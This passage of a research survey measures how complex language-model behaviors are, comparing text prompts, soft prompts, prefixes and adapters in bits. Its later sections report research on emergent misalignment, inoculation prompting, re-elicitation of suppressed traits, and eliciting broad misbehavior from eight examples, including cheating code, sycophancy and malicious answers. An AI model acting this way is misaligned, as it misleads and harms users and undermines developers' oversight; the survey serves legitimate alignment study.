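Ordinary prompt tuning gave misleading counts of the vectors needed. If the threshold for role-play on Qwen3-4B is a score of 90, the conditional distance is one, because the single behavior-equivalent token reaches that score. With ordinary prompt tuning, the score fell as the number of vectors rose from one to 16, so someone who tried only that method might have concluded that no soft prompt works. Those vectors were trained on the dataset's reference answers rather than the model's own answers under the full prompt.

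It is less clear whether these behaviors are natural to the model. One of the roles was Jack Sparrow, a film character who presumably appeared in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data. The vector might encode little more than his name, so a text prompt of a few words might work nearly as well. Dong and colleagues' main comparisons do not include such a prompt. Testing invented characters with arbitrary habits would show how much of a long instruction one vector can hold in a form the model can use.

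### Targets that a Bayesian predictor cannot reach

Some behaviors may be impossible to produce with a soft prompt of any length, which would make their complexity infinite. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) look for such cases in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* by treating a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, the view that also underlies the count of demonstrations.

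On this view, a long enough text prompt can get the model to perform any single task with a positive prior. It may not work for a mixture of several tasks, because evidence usually narrows the possibilities down to one. It may also not work for a task that requires behavior unlike anything in the pretraining mixture.

To test this, Genewein's team pretrained a small transformer and an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time into a fixed-size memory). The training data were sequences of 100 coin tosses, and each sequence came from a new coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After h heads in n tosses, the ideal predictor for such data gives heads a probability of

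(h + 1) / (n + 2)

The first target was a single coin that gives heads 20% of the time. Someone who knew the coin would predict 20% whatever the earlier tosses had been. After a prompt of one head and five tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a 25% chance, and one more head raises that to 33%. After a prompt of 199 heads and 799 tails, it gives heads exactly a 20% chance, and one more toss hardly changes that. Text prompts can therefore get as close to the target as one likes, but only by becoming longer.

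The team tried all 64 prompts of six tosses, and none made the networks optimal for this coin. A soft prompt of six vectors made both networks optimal by putting them into a state that no six tosses could produce. The soft prompt was trained on sequences of 50 tosses and still worked well at 200.

For the second target, each sequence came from one of two coins with equal probability, one giving heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The ideal predictor for this pair starts with a 50% chance of heads and quickly settles near 20% or 80%. After eight heads in ten tosses it predicts 80%, because the odds favor the 80% coin by 4,096 to 1. The predictor for coins of every bias gives 75% at that point. Adding a prompt of three heads and three tails worsens its prediction to 67%, because the prompt counts as evidence that the coin is close to fair. No sequence of tosses can narrow this predictor's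 possibilities to just two separate biases.

Six soft-prompt vectors improved the networks' predictions for the two coins but did not make them optimal, and 25 vectors were only slightly better. Training all the weights succeeded, as did LoRA on the transformer, which adds a small trainable low-rank matrix to each of the chosen weight matrices. This target is therefore a good candidate for infinite complexity relative to the pretrained networks when the threshold is close to the optimum. Bayes' rule implies that no text prompt can get an ideal predictor to this target. The evidence for soft prompts is experimental, because a free vector does not correspond to any observed tosses. The same training method succeeded with the single coin, so a poor optimizer is a less likely explanation for the failure with two.

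A different pretraining mixture can remove the obstacle. Genewein and colleagues describe an artificial mixture in which the opening tokens are a program that specifies which coins to expect, so a short prompt can select any combination. With a real language model, a sentence saying that the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time might work the same way. They also consider an ideal predictor that gives some weight to every computable process. Prompts can bring it arbitrarily close to any computable target, but the prompts in their proof get longer as the required accuracy or the length of the predicted text increases. It is an open question whether short prompts would be enough.

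### Soft prompts for untrained networks

Genewein's team found that soft prompts made an untrained transformer, with random weights, predict coin tosses well. This is surprising on the Bayesian account, because the network has learned no tasks for a prompt to select. With six vectors, the transformer came close to the ideal predictor for coins of every kind and fairly close to the ideal predictor for the two coins. Its predictions quickly got worse after 50 tosses, the length of the sequences used to train the vectors. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

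The attention mechanism explains part of this. An attention layer compares the current input with each earlier position, turns the comparisons into weights, and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that with a suitable soft prompt, a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. They choose the prompt vectors so that the attention weights decrease with distance from the input. The prompt then works like a table of sample points with the desired output at each, and the layer averages the outputs of the points nearest to the input. A closer approximation requires a longer prompt, larger numbers in the vectors or a wider network.

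A soft prompt can supply a behavior itself, with the network providing only a general mechanism for reading the prompt. Eliciting a behavior with a soft prompt is therefore weaker evidence that the model had already learned it than eliciting it with a few ordinary words.

### Why a prefix cannot redirect attention

There are also structural limits on what a prompt can change. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive one from the formula for attention. Position i gives each position j a score, and the attention it pays to j is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all positions. A vector placed in front adds one more term to the sum but leaves the other scores as they were. Let Aᵢⱼ be the attention that i pays to j without the added vector, and αᵢ the share that the added vector takes. The attention to j becomes

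A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) · Aᵢⱼ

If a word divides its attention 60%, 30% and 10% among three other words and the prompt takes half, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%. Their ratios are the same as before. Without a prompt the layer's output at position i is tᵢ, and with one it is

t′ᵢ = αᵢ · v + (1 − αᵢ) · tᵢ

where v depends on the added vector and not on the content. The prompt pulls every output toward v, more strongly at some positions than at others. Longer prompts offer more directions in which to pull, but they also leave the ratios unchanged. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because it can change the weights from which the scores are computed.

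In a small experiment, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. When they fine-tuned all its weights to sort in descending order, it reached 85% accuracy. With prefix tuning at one position, which is at least as powerful as a soft prompt of one vector, it reached 0%. The pretrained model attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it start with the largest.

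Prefixes worked much better when pretraining had covered the target task. The team trained another model on four tasks without indicating which one applied: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. A prefix could then select any of the four, with accuracies from 90% to 98%. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix of ten positions produced a new combination, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But accuracy was only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred. In a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92% on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%.

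The proof covers how one layer attends to given inputs. A prompt changes that layer's output, which feeds into the next layer, so it indirectly changes where the next layer attends. Petrov's team shows that this indirect influence is more restricted than fine-tuning's, but doesn't prove that deep models cannot learn new tasks from prompts. The counting task was tested with only a few prefix lengths in small models, so the failures don't show that its complexity is infinite.

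### Minimum lengths for memorizing data

The counting argument for text prompts also gives a minimum number of vectors for a task that consists of arbitrary facts. Suppose that each of n inputs needs a one-token answer and that the answers follow no pattern. Under deterministic decoding, k vectors can cover every possible answer key only if

k ≥ n · log₂ V / (d · b)

For a million such answers and Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to at least 259 vectors. A particular key may need fewer if the model already produces some of the answers.

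For some data, adding more vectors does not help. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves this for a single-layer transformer with fixed weights, under certain assumptions about the weights and the data. The proof uses a dataset of two examples that share a token but need different outputs for it. In a single layer, the shared token divides its attention among the prompt vectors in the same proportions in both examples, so by Petrov's formula the prompt pulls both outputs toward the same point v. If the directions of the two desired outputs are not compatible with a common v, no prompt of any length can produce both. With more layers, the shared token can reach the later layers in a different form in each example, so this argument no longer applies.

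### Transformers built to be prompted

Prompting can still be very flexible despite the limit on attention if the weights are designed for it. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector can specify any mapping from one input token to one output token. The vector lists the output for each possible input, and the network looks up the right one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V such mappings, and one ordinary token could select at most V of them.

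The same three researchers went further in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), proving that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any smooth function on a sphere to any accuracy, given the right prefix. For functions from sequences to sequences, the network needs more layers as the sequences get longer, but higher accuracy requires only a longer prefix.

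Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), explains why this does not contradict the earlier theorem. The prefix still cannot change how the content attends to other content, but the construction relies on how the content attends to the prefix, much as Hsu and Lai's table of sample points does. Petrov set out to prove that prompting has a fundamental limit but concluded the opposite. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* had already proved a universality result, but it let the transformer grow with the required accuracy. Petrov objects that such a model can store every possible mapping in advance, so the prompt only has to pick one.

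*Ask, and it shall be given* proves a similar result for ordinary computation. A single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. Prompting complexity has no invariance theorem in general, but one would partly hold for such a transformer, because it could be prompted to imitate any other model, as long as everything fitted in the context.

All these theorems show that suitable weights exist, but pretraining may not produce them. Petrov also lists simplifications, such as ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic and the normalization layers of real transformers. So in most cases, whether a given behavior has infinite complexity for a real model is still an empirical question.

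Petrov and colleagues argue that prompts cannot teach a model new harmful behaviors, so successful adversarial prompts show that safety training has only masked the unwanted skills. The universality theorems weaken the premise as a general claim, but the conclusion still has support for short text prompts. Ten tokens carry at most about 170 bits, which is too little to convey a complicated skill, so most of the skill must already be in the model. A single soft-prompt vector for Llama-3.1-8B has room for 65,536 bits, so eliciting a skill with one is much weaker evidence that the model already had it.

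## Prompts, training data and weight changes measured in bits

A computer stores tokens, training examples, soft-prompt vectors and trained weights as strings of bits, so one can compare their lengths in bits. Because they are different units, one cannot tell from their counts alone whether a ten-token prompt is a smaller intervention than fine-tuning on a hundred examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made this comparison in bits for text prompts, training data and adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a frozen model.

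Vergara-Browne's team wanted to settle a dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. Some supporters cite how few examples fine-tuning needs, others how few weights have to change, and others how much a good prompt can do. The team argues that they have all found the same thing, a short program that adapts the model to a task.

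### Task complexity

A task T consists of a distribution over inputs x and a function S that scores outputs, as in the general form of the measure. The difference is that the added object is now a program P, which receives the model's weights θ as a free input and can do anything with them. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : E[S(x, P(x, θ))] ≥ δ }

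A program can put a prompt in front of the input, train the model further, or add new weights. Because prompting is one of these options, task complexity is at most the length of a compressed prompt plus the length of the code that applies it.

Without θ, the program has to contain everything it needs, including any knowledge of language. The team defines the information a model contains about a task as C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), the number of bits that access to the model saves. Nobody can yet estimate this difference well, because that would require a short program that solves the task without a pretrained model. The difference cannot be much larger than the complexity of the weights, since a program could always include a compressed copy of them.

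### Three kinds of program

The programs in the experiments are Python scripts with a data file attached.

The file for a prompt holds a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. The script decodes this text by arithmetic coding, using the model's own probabilities, and puts it before every test question.

For training data, the file holds a compressed subset of the training examples. The script decodes one batch, trains the model on it, decodes the next batch with the updated model, and continues until the file ends. It then answers the test questions with the fine-tuned weights, which the file does not have to contain because the script re-creates them.

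For an adapter, the team trains LoRA matrices on the full dataset, then stores them in the file at 16 bits per number. In a variant called Bayesian-LoRA, training also chooses each matrix's rank and numerical precision to save bits.

The length of a program does not measure how long it takes to run. For example, a program that stores training data may have to repeat a long training run before it answers its first question.

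### Length and performance

The team tested three pretrained models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were the GSM8K word problems, translation from English to French, and IFEval, a set of requests with rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase. For each model and task, they plotted length against performance and kept only the programs that no other program matched on both counts. Some points on these curves are:

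| Pretrained model | Task | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | about 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | about 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | about 50 billion | 58.4% |

Before adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation. The 4,358-bit program therefore improved Olmo3-32B by more than 40 percentage points, while a program about 275 times as long added only six more. A single figure for the complexity of "solving GSM8K" would not show that most of the improvement came from the short program.

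Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training subsets at middle lengths and adapters at the longest, though the boundaries varied with the model and task. Adapters need more bits partly because of how they are stored. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model has about 3 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 48 million bits.

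New weights can take up far more storage than the information that fine-tuning added. Earlier work had compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per weight and called this small. At that rate, the difference for SmolLM3 would take 3 billion bits. Vergara-Browne's team points out that the whole GSM8K training set compresses to about 30 million bits, a hundredth of that. A script can re-create the fine-tuned weights from the data, so the data and the script together completely describe the change.

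By the same argument, the figure of 50 billion bits in the last row of the table is probably more than a thousand times too high. It is about the number of bits needed to store all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each. A program that stored the compressed training data and repeated the same training run should reach the same score with tens of millions of bits, provided that the run can be reproduced exactly.

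### What post-training changes

The team drew the same curves for SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B with random weights and for fully post-trained versions of both models. With random weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K or 26.6% on IFEval. Pretraining made much higher scores reachable, but the best scores required programs of megabytes or more.

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. SmolLM3's best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. On this account, post-training shortens the program needed to reach a performance that pretraining made possible.

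However, the developers of both models had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. The post-trained weights therefore already contained some of the information that a program had to supply to the pretrained model. The drop in complexity may be larger on these two tasks than on tasks that post-training did not cover.

### How much of a program is the prompt

The script for the prompt methods takes up 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program uses a prompt method, as most of the shortest programs on the curves do, the prompt takes up only 654 bits, or a little over 200 tokens at 3 bits per token. The other 85% of the program is Python code for loading the model and running the test. Even running the model without a prompt takes a 2,952-bit script, so a behavior that the model shows by default has a complexity above zero on this scale.

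The invariance theorem is of limited use for short programs, because a constant of a few thousand bits would be several times the length of the prompt. The difference between two prompts in the same script is more informative than either total.

The totals would be much higher if they included the software libraries that run the model and decode the files. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all Python libraries as part of the machine, which is reasonable because any practical method would use them. They acknowledge that someone could abuse the rule by moving an entire program into a library.

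All the lengths are upper bounds, and those for prompts may be especially loose. The team varied the number of examples in a prompt but wrote the explanations by hand and did not search for better wording. Zip compression reduced the adapters' stored weights by about 20%, but the team left it out because it was slow. The team also tried combining a training subset with a few learned numbers that set how strongly each training step counted, but this did not produce better programs.

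### Soft prompts on the same scale

The comparison leaves out soft prompts, but a program could store their vectors in its data file too. At 16 bits per number, one vector of 4,096 numbers takes 65,536 bits, which is 15 times as long as the 4,358-bit program and 100 times as long as the prompt the program probably contains. Smaller models have shorter vectors, and Kuratov and colleagues give 32,768 bits for a vector of 2,048 numbers.

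In the experiment by Zhang's team, the two soft-prompt vectors that recovered half of the mathematics expert's gain take 92,160 bits, and the 32 that recovered nine-tenths take about 1.5 million. This would put soft prompts roughly in the size range where Vergara-Browne's team found that training subsets work best, between text prompts and ordinary adapters.

Quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, would shorten it. At 4 bits per number, the vector of 4,096 numbers takes 16,384 bits, and at one bit it takes 4,096, still nearly as many as the whole 4,358-bit program. Experiments would have to show how much precision a soft prompt can lose before it stops working. It may be a lot, since the vectors that reproduced long texts used only about a tenth of their bits or less. But when Morris and colleagues trained very small adapters, 32-bit numbers gave better results than 16-bit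 numbers, even when the total number of bits was the same and there were therefore half as many numbers.

Getting below one bit per number requires computing the vector from a smaller set of numbers. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for 100 tasks. Each prompt had 100 vectors, containing 76,800 numbers in total. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a soft prompt into 250 numbers and reconstructs it from them. For a new task, they froze the reconstruction part and trained only the 250 numbers. This retained 83% of the performance of ordinary prompt tuning on 20 new tasks, and 97% on the original 100 with new training data. The percentages compare final scores, so they do not measure how much of the improvement from prompt tuning was kept.

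At 16 bits per number, this cuts the soft prompt from 1.2 million bits to 4,000. But the program also needs the network that turns the 250 numbers into vectors, and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) puts the autoencoder at 78 million parameters. If a program had to include all of them at 16 bits each, the method would save bits only after about a thousand tasks. Leaving the network out of the count would make each task look simple, because the count would omit what the network had learned from the other tasks.

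A program could also store the training examples and retrain the soft prompt. Qin and colleagues used at most 32 training examples per task. If each had 100 tokens at 3 bits per token, they would take 9,600 bits, less than a hundredth of the size of the uncompressed soft prompt. The number of vectors times their size is therefore only an upper bound on the information in a soft prompt, and can be a very loose one.

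### Prefixes as adapters

Any two files can be compared in bits, but the comparison does not show whether a prompt and a weight change do the same thing inside the network. The two are closely connected in prefix tuning, which trains the activations at the added positions in every layer. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that a prefix acts much like a type of adapter older than LoRA.

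This older adapter takes a vector h inside the network, reduces it to r numbers, applies a simple function f to them, expands the result to full size and adds it to h:

h → h + f(h · W₁) · W₂

The number r is called the bottleneck width. W₁ and W₂ are the trained matrices, and the change to h is always a combination of the r rows of W₂.

With a prefix of l positions, an attention layer compares its input x with each of the l added positions. This gives l numbers, which the layer turns into weights that add up to one. It uses them to average l trained vectors and mixes the average with its normal output h:

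h → (1 − λ) · h + λ · softmax(x · W₁) · W₂

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, softmax is the function that produces the weights, and W₂ contains the l trained vectors. Petrov's team later used this mixing rule to show that a prefix cannot redirect attention within the content. The change again comes from a fixed set of l vectors, so the prefix length corresponds to the bottleneck width.

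A prefix still differs from the usual adapter. It mixes its contribution with the normal output instead of adding it, and it computes that contribution from the layer's input rather than the output. It also acts separately on each attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs side by side), and it can directly change only attention.

In a model that reads from left to right, copying the activations that a soft prompt produces into a prefix of the same length gives the same behavior. So if k soft-prompt vectors are enough for a behavior, then so is a prefix of length k, which is a special kind of adapter with a bottleneck width of k, but the reverse does not hold.

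The methods also differ in how many numbers they train per unit of length or rank. A LoRA adapter of rank r changes a weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, which for a d × d matrix have 2 · r · d numbers between them. The following table uses the counts that He and colleagues give for each attention layer and assumes a model with 32 such layers and a width of 4,096:

| Method | Trained numbers | Bits at 16 per number |
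|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, one vector | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Prefix, one position | 262,144 | 4.2 million |
| Adapter after each attention layer, width 1 | 262,144 | 4.2 million |
| LoRA on two matrices per layer, rank 1 | 524,288 | 8.4 million |

A rank-one LoRA adapter of this kind has as many numbers as 128 soft-prompt vectors, but the two may not be equally powerful, because where trained numbers enter the network can matter more than how many there are. He and colleagues compared methods on translation from English to Romanian. When they trained about 0.1% as many numbers as the model had weights, prompt tuning scored 21.0 BLEU and a prefix of 30 positions scored 35.2. An attention adapter of width 30 scored 33.7, but at a width of 200 it tied with a prefix of 200 positions at 35.6. Fine-tuning all the weights scored 37.3.

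### How few trained numbers are enough

An ordinary adapter trains far more parameters than many tasks need. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one closes when only a small, random subset of parameters is trained. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share closed followed a logistic curve between these points, and the pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task.

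This is a weight-space counterpart of Nordby's conditional distance, with trained parameters in place of vectors. It also gives only upper bounds. At 16 bits each, 10 to 100 parameters take 160 to 1,600 bits. A program does not have to list the randomly chosen parameters, because it can regenerate the choice from a short seed. The 95% level takes roughly as many trained numbers as one to a few soft-prompt vectors contain.

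Morris and colleagues went lower still with a method called TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix, it computes the main directions in which the matrix acts, combines them through fixed random matrices, and learns only how strongly to apply each combination. Many weight matrices can share the same learned numbers, so one number is enough to define an adapter. Everything else can be recomputed from the frozen weights and a seed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised training on worked solutions:

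| Trained numbers | Bits | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take no more bits than about 70 tokens of ordinary English. So weight changes can be short, and adapters fall at the long end of the curves because of the particular adapters compared. But this model was easy to improve. It had already been instruction-tuned, and Vergara-Browne's team found that post-trained models need very little additional information on GSM8K. Morris's team notes that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers for the same performance.

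The gap between the two columns means that the measured complexity depends on the training method. Morris's team suggests that supervised training uses capacity on details of the worked solutions that are irrelevant to correctness. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit per attempt. The team also suggests that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

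### Information that fine-tuning absorbs

The length of a stored file can include information that is useless for new inputs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that excludes it. Let ℓᵢ be the surprisal of the label of training example i just before the model trains on it, n the number of examples, and L the average surprisal of a new label after training. The excess description length is

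EDL = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ − n · L

The sum is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs and the starting model, and who repeats each training step as the labels arrive. Programs that store training data work almost the same way, except that they must also include the inputs. Subtracting n · L removes the part that would remain unpredictable even after training.

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels follow a rule. The model soon learns the rule, so sending all the labels takes 150 bits. After training, each new label takes 0.05 bits, or 50 bits per 1,000, so the model has absorbed 150 − 50 = 100 bits. If the labels are coin tosses, each takes one bit both before and after training, so the model has absorbed nothing that generalizes.

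Excess description length is meant to separate abilities that fine-tuning surfaces from abilities it teaches, because a model can score equally low on both before training. *Bits That Count* reports that surfacing an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. The paper also uses its measurements to estimate how much predictive information a given number of trained parameters can hold, and that estimate predicted when LoRA would do worse than full fine-tuning. Excess description length depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the task, so it lacks the invariance of task complexity.

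### When two measures disagree

Even two ways of measuring the same text prompt can put behaviors in opposite orders. Suppose behavior A needs a 60-token instruction in ordinary English, and behavior B needs a 20-token instruction made up of random code words:

| Measure | Behavior A | Behavior B | Simpler behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60 | 20 | B |
| Bits, after compression by the model | 180 | 340 | A |
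| Soft-prompt vectors | perhaps 1 | perhaps 1 | neither |

The bit counts use assumed rates of 3 bits per token for ordinary English and 17 for random tokens. Behavior B has the shorter prompt, but that prompt is harder to guess and takes more space to store. Counting vectors may not distinguish the two behaviors, because one vector can hold either instruction.

Measurements based on prompts and on weight changes can also differ in real models. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a random fraction of the numbers in a LoRA adapter for Gemma3-27b-it, which is known to express apparent emotional distress, but only after several turns of conversation. They used 450 examples of distressed answers and, in a separate run, examples of English questions answered in modern Greek. They compared each result with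 that of training the whole adapter on the same data.

Training 5% of the adapter was enough to make the model express distress about as strongly as training all of it, while answering in Greek took at least 25%. Distress is therefore the simpler behavior by this measure. A prompt of a few words should be enough to get answers in Greek, and a direct request for distress is probably about as short. But if the prompt may not ask for distress directly and has to bring it about through a long conversation, Greek is much simpler by prompt length.

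The difference between the fractions may be smaller than it appears, because Kane and colleagues elsewhere put the share needed for distress at 15% to 25%. They also did not search for the shortest prompts. Still, the Greek prompt only has to get the model to use a language it knows, while fine-tuning has to make it use Greek when nobody has asked for it. With distress, fine-tuning strengthens a tendency the model already has.

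## Whether easily prompted behaviors are easily learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data usually fit more than one behavior, and prompt length might indicate which one a model will learn. The reasoning is that fine-tuning favors behaviors that are simple relative to the pretrained model, and that the length of the shortest prompt that produces a behavior approximates how simple it is. So if two behaviors fit the training data equally well, fine-tuning will probably produce the one with the shorter prompt. If this is right, developers could compare prompts before training to learn which unwanted behaviors to watch for.

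An ideal Bayesian learner could strongly favor behaviors that have short prompts. Suppose it gives each behavior a prior of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest prompt for it. A behavior with a 20-bit prompt then starts out about a thousand times as probable as one with a 30-bit prompt. Data that are equally likely under both behaviors don't change that ratio, but five training examples that are each four times as likely under the second behavior make the two equally probable. The difference in prompt length therefore matters only when the data barely distinguish the behaviors.

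Gradient descent starts from the pretrained weights and changes them in small steps, so it tends to reach behaviors that small weight changes can produce. Because it is not Bayesian inference over prompts, experiments are needed to determine whether short prompts elicit the same behaviors.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is a natural test case. Models fine-tuned on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, sometimes misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by promoting anti-human views. The training data are consistent with at least two behaviors, writing insecure code and being malicious in general, and the models partly learn the general one.

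Prompt length probably doesn't explain why a model learns general malice more easily than it learns to write flawed code while staying otherwise harmless. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-word prompt for general malice, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and a 38-word prompt for the narrow behavior. But the 38-word prompt is longer than it needs to be. The model is harmless by default, so "Write insecure code" would probably be enough. That is shorter than the prompt for malice, so judging by prompt length, we would expect the model to learn the narrow behavior instead.

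Fine-tuning seems to produce the broad behavior consistently. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would lead to a narrower solution. No run had much better alignment scores on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. This supports the idea that fine-tuning is more likely to reach some solutions than others that also fit the training data, but it doesn't show that prompt length is the reason.

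### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting provides better evidence for a link between prompts and fine-tuning. Developers take every training example that shows an unwanted trait and add a prompt that asks for the trait, then remove the prompt after training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added prompt, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. The six-word prompt about malice likewise greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

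Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. The formula for the training loss shows how this could work. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, gradient descent raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The prompt then reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05, which makes the increase in the score about a twentieth as large.

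A further experiment changed what a prompt elicits without changing its wording. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." and in capital letters when told "You are Alice." They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish. "You are Bob." now prevented the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did, although it had not worked before the model learned to associate Bob with Spanish. "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals. "You are Bob." was the same length before and after, so its effect on training depended on what the model associated with it.

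A second team tested whether prompts that elicit a trait more strongly also prevent it better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how often each candidate prompt produced the unwanted behavior before training, then how well it worked as an inoculation:

| Unwanted behavior | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher because they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
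| Writing harassing replies on Reddit | Qwen2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation. The comparison also included neutral and irrelevant instructions, so part of each correlation may only reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. Some prompts were clear exceptions. Three made Gemma agree with users very often but inoculated poorly, and one worked example of cheating code did not make Mixtral cheat but inoculated it well. In a fifth case, no correlation could be calculated because no prompt got the Qwen2 base model to write cheating code, but several of the prompts still inoculated it.

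These experiments compare different prompts for the same behavior. They show that a prompt can replace some of the weight changes that would otherwise be needed, as one would expect if both supply the same missing information. But the three-step argument compares different behaviors, and a correlation among prompts for one behavior doesn't show which of two behaviors training would produce.

### Traits that come back

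Some of the inoculation effect comes from the model tying what it learns to the training prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* studies this in seven setups. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt weakened the tie, which helped the wanted trait carry over to ordinary use but also brought back more of the unwanted one. The tie cannot explain the whole effect, because Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions worked much worse than relevant ones.

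An inoculated model can therefore behave well by default and still be easy to prompt into the trait. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models inoculated against emergent misalignment still showed it under some harmless system prompts. Tan and colleagues elicited it even with "You write secure code". In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts worked best when they put the model into an internal state like the one it had been in during training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did. The tests covered two behaviors and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

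### Misbehavior learned from eight examples

If broad misbehavior is simple for a model, a few demonstrations should elicit it without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, using bad financial advice and dangerous sports advice from datasets also used to produce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice, then asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. They repeated this with ten separate sets of eight for each topic.

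Misaligned answers were more common when the advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers than when the same advice appeared as quoted documents. The difference was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports, and the rate with documents stayed below 1%. The gap hardly changed when the team dropped every question related to money, physical danger, medicine, lawbreaking or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35 questions, the rate of misaligned answers was 28.6% when the financial advice appeared as earlier answers and 1.1% when it appeared as documents.

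Grok 4.1 had a gap of only 10.9 points for finance, and several other models had none. The team's candidates included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. A model's failure to misbehave after eight examples may also be weak evidence that the behavior is hard to elicit, because the result depends heavily on how the examples are framed. When the team told Gemini to continue in the style of the quoted financial documents, its rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to 68.0%.

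If the three-step argument is right, Gemini should also become broadly misaligned more readily in fine-tuning than the models with no gap. Testing this would require training both kinds of model on the same examples. The existing evidence on fine-tuning comes mostly from other models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5.

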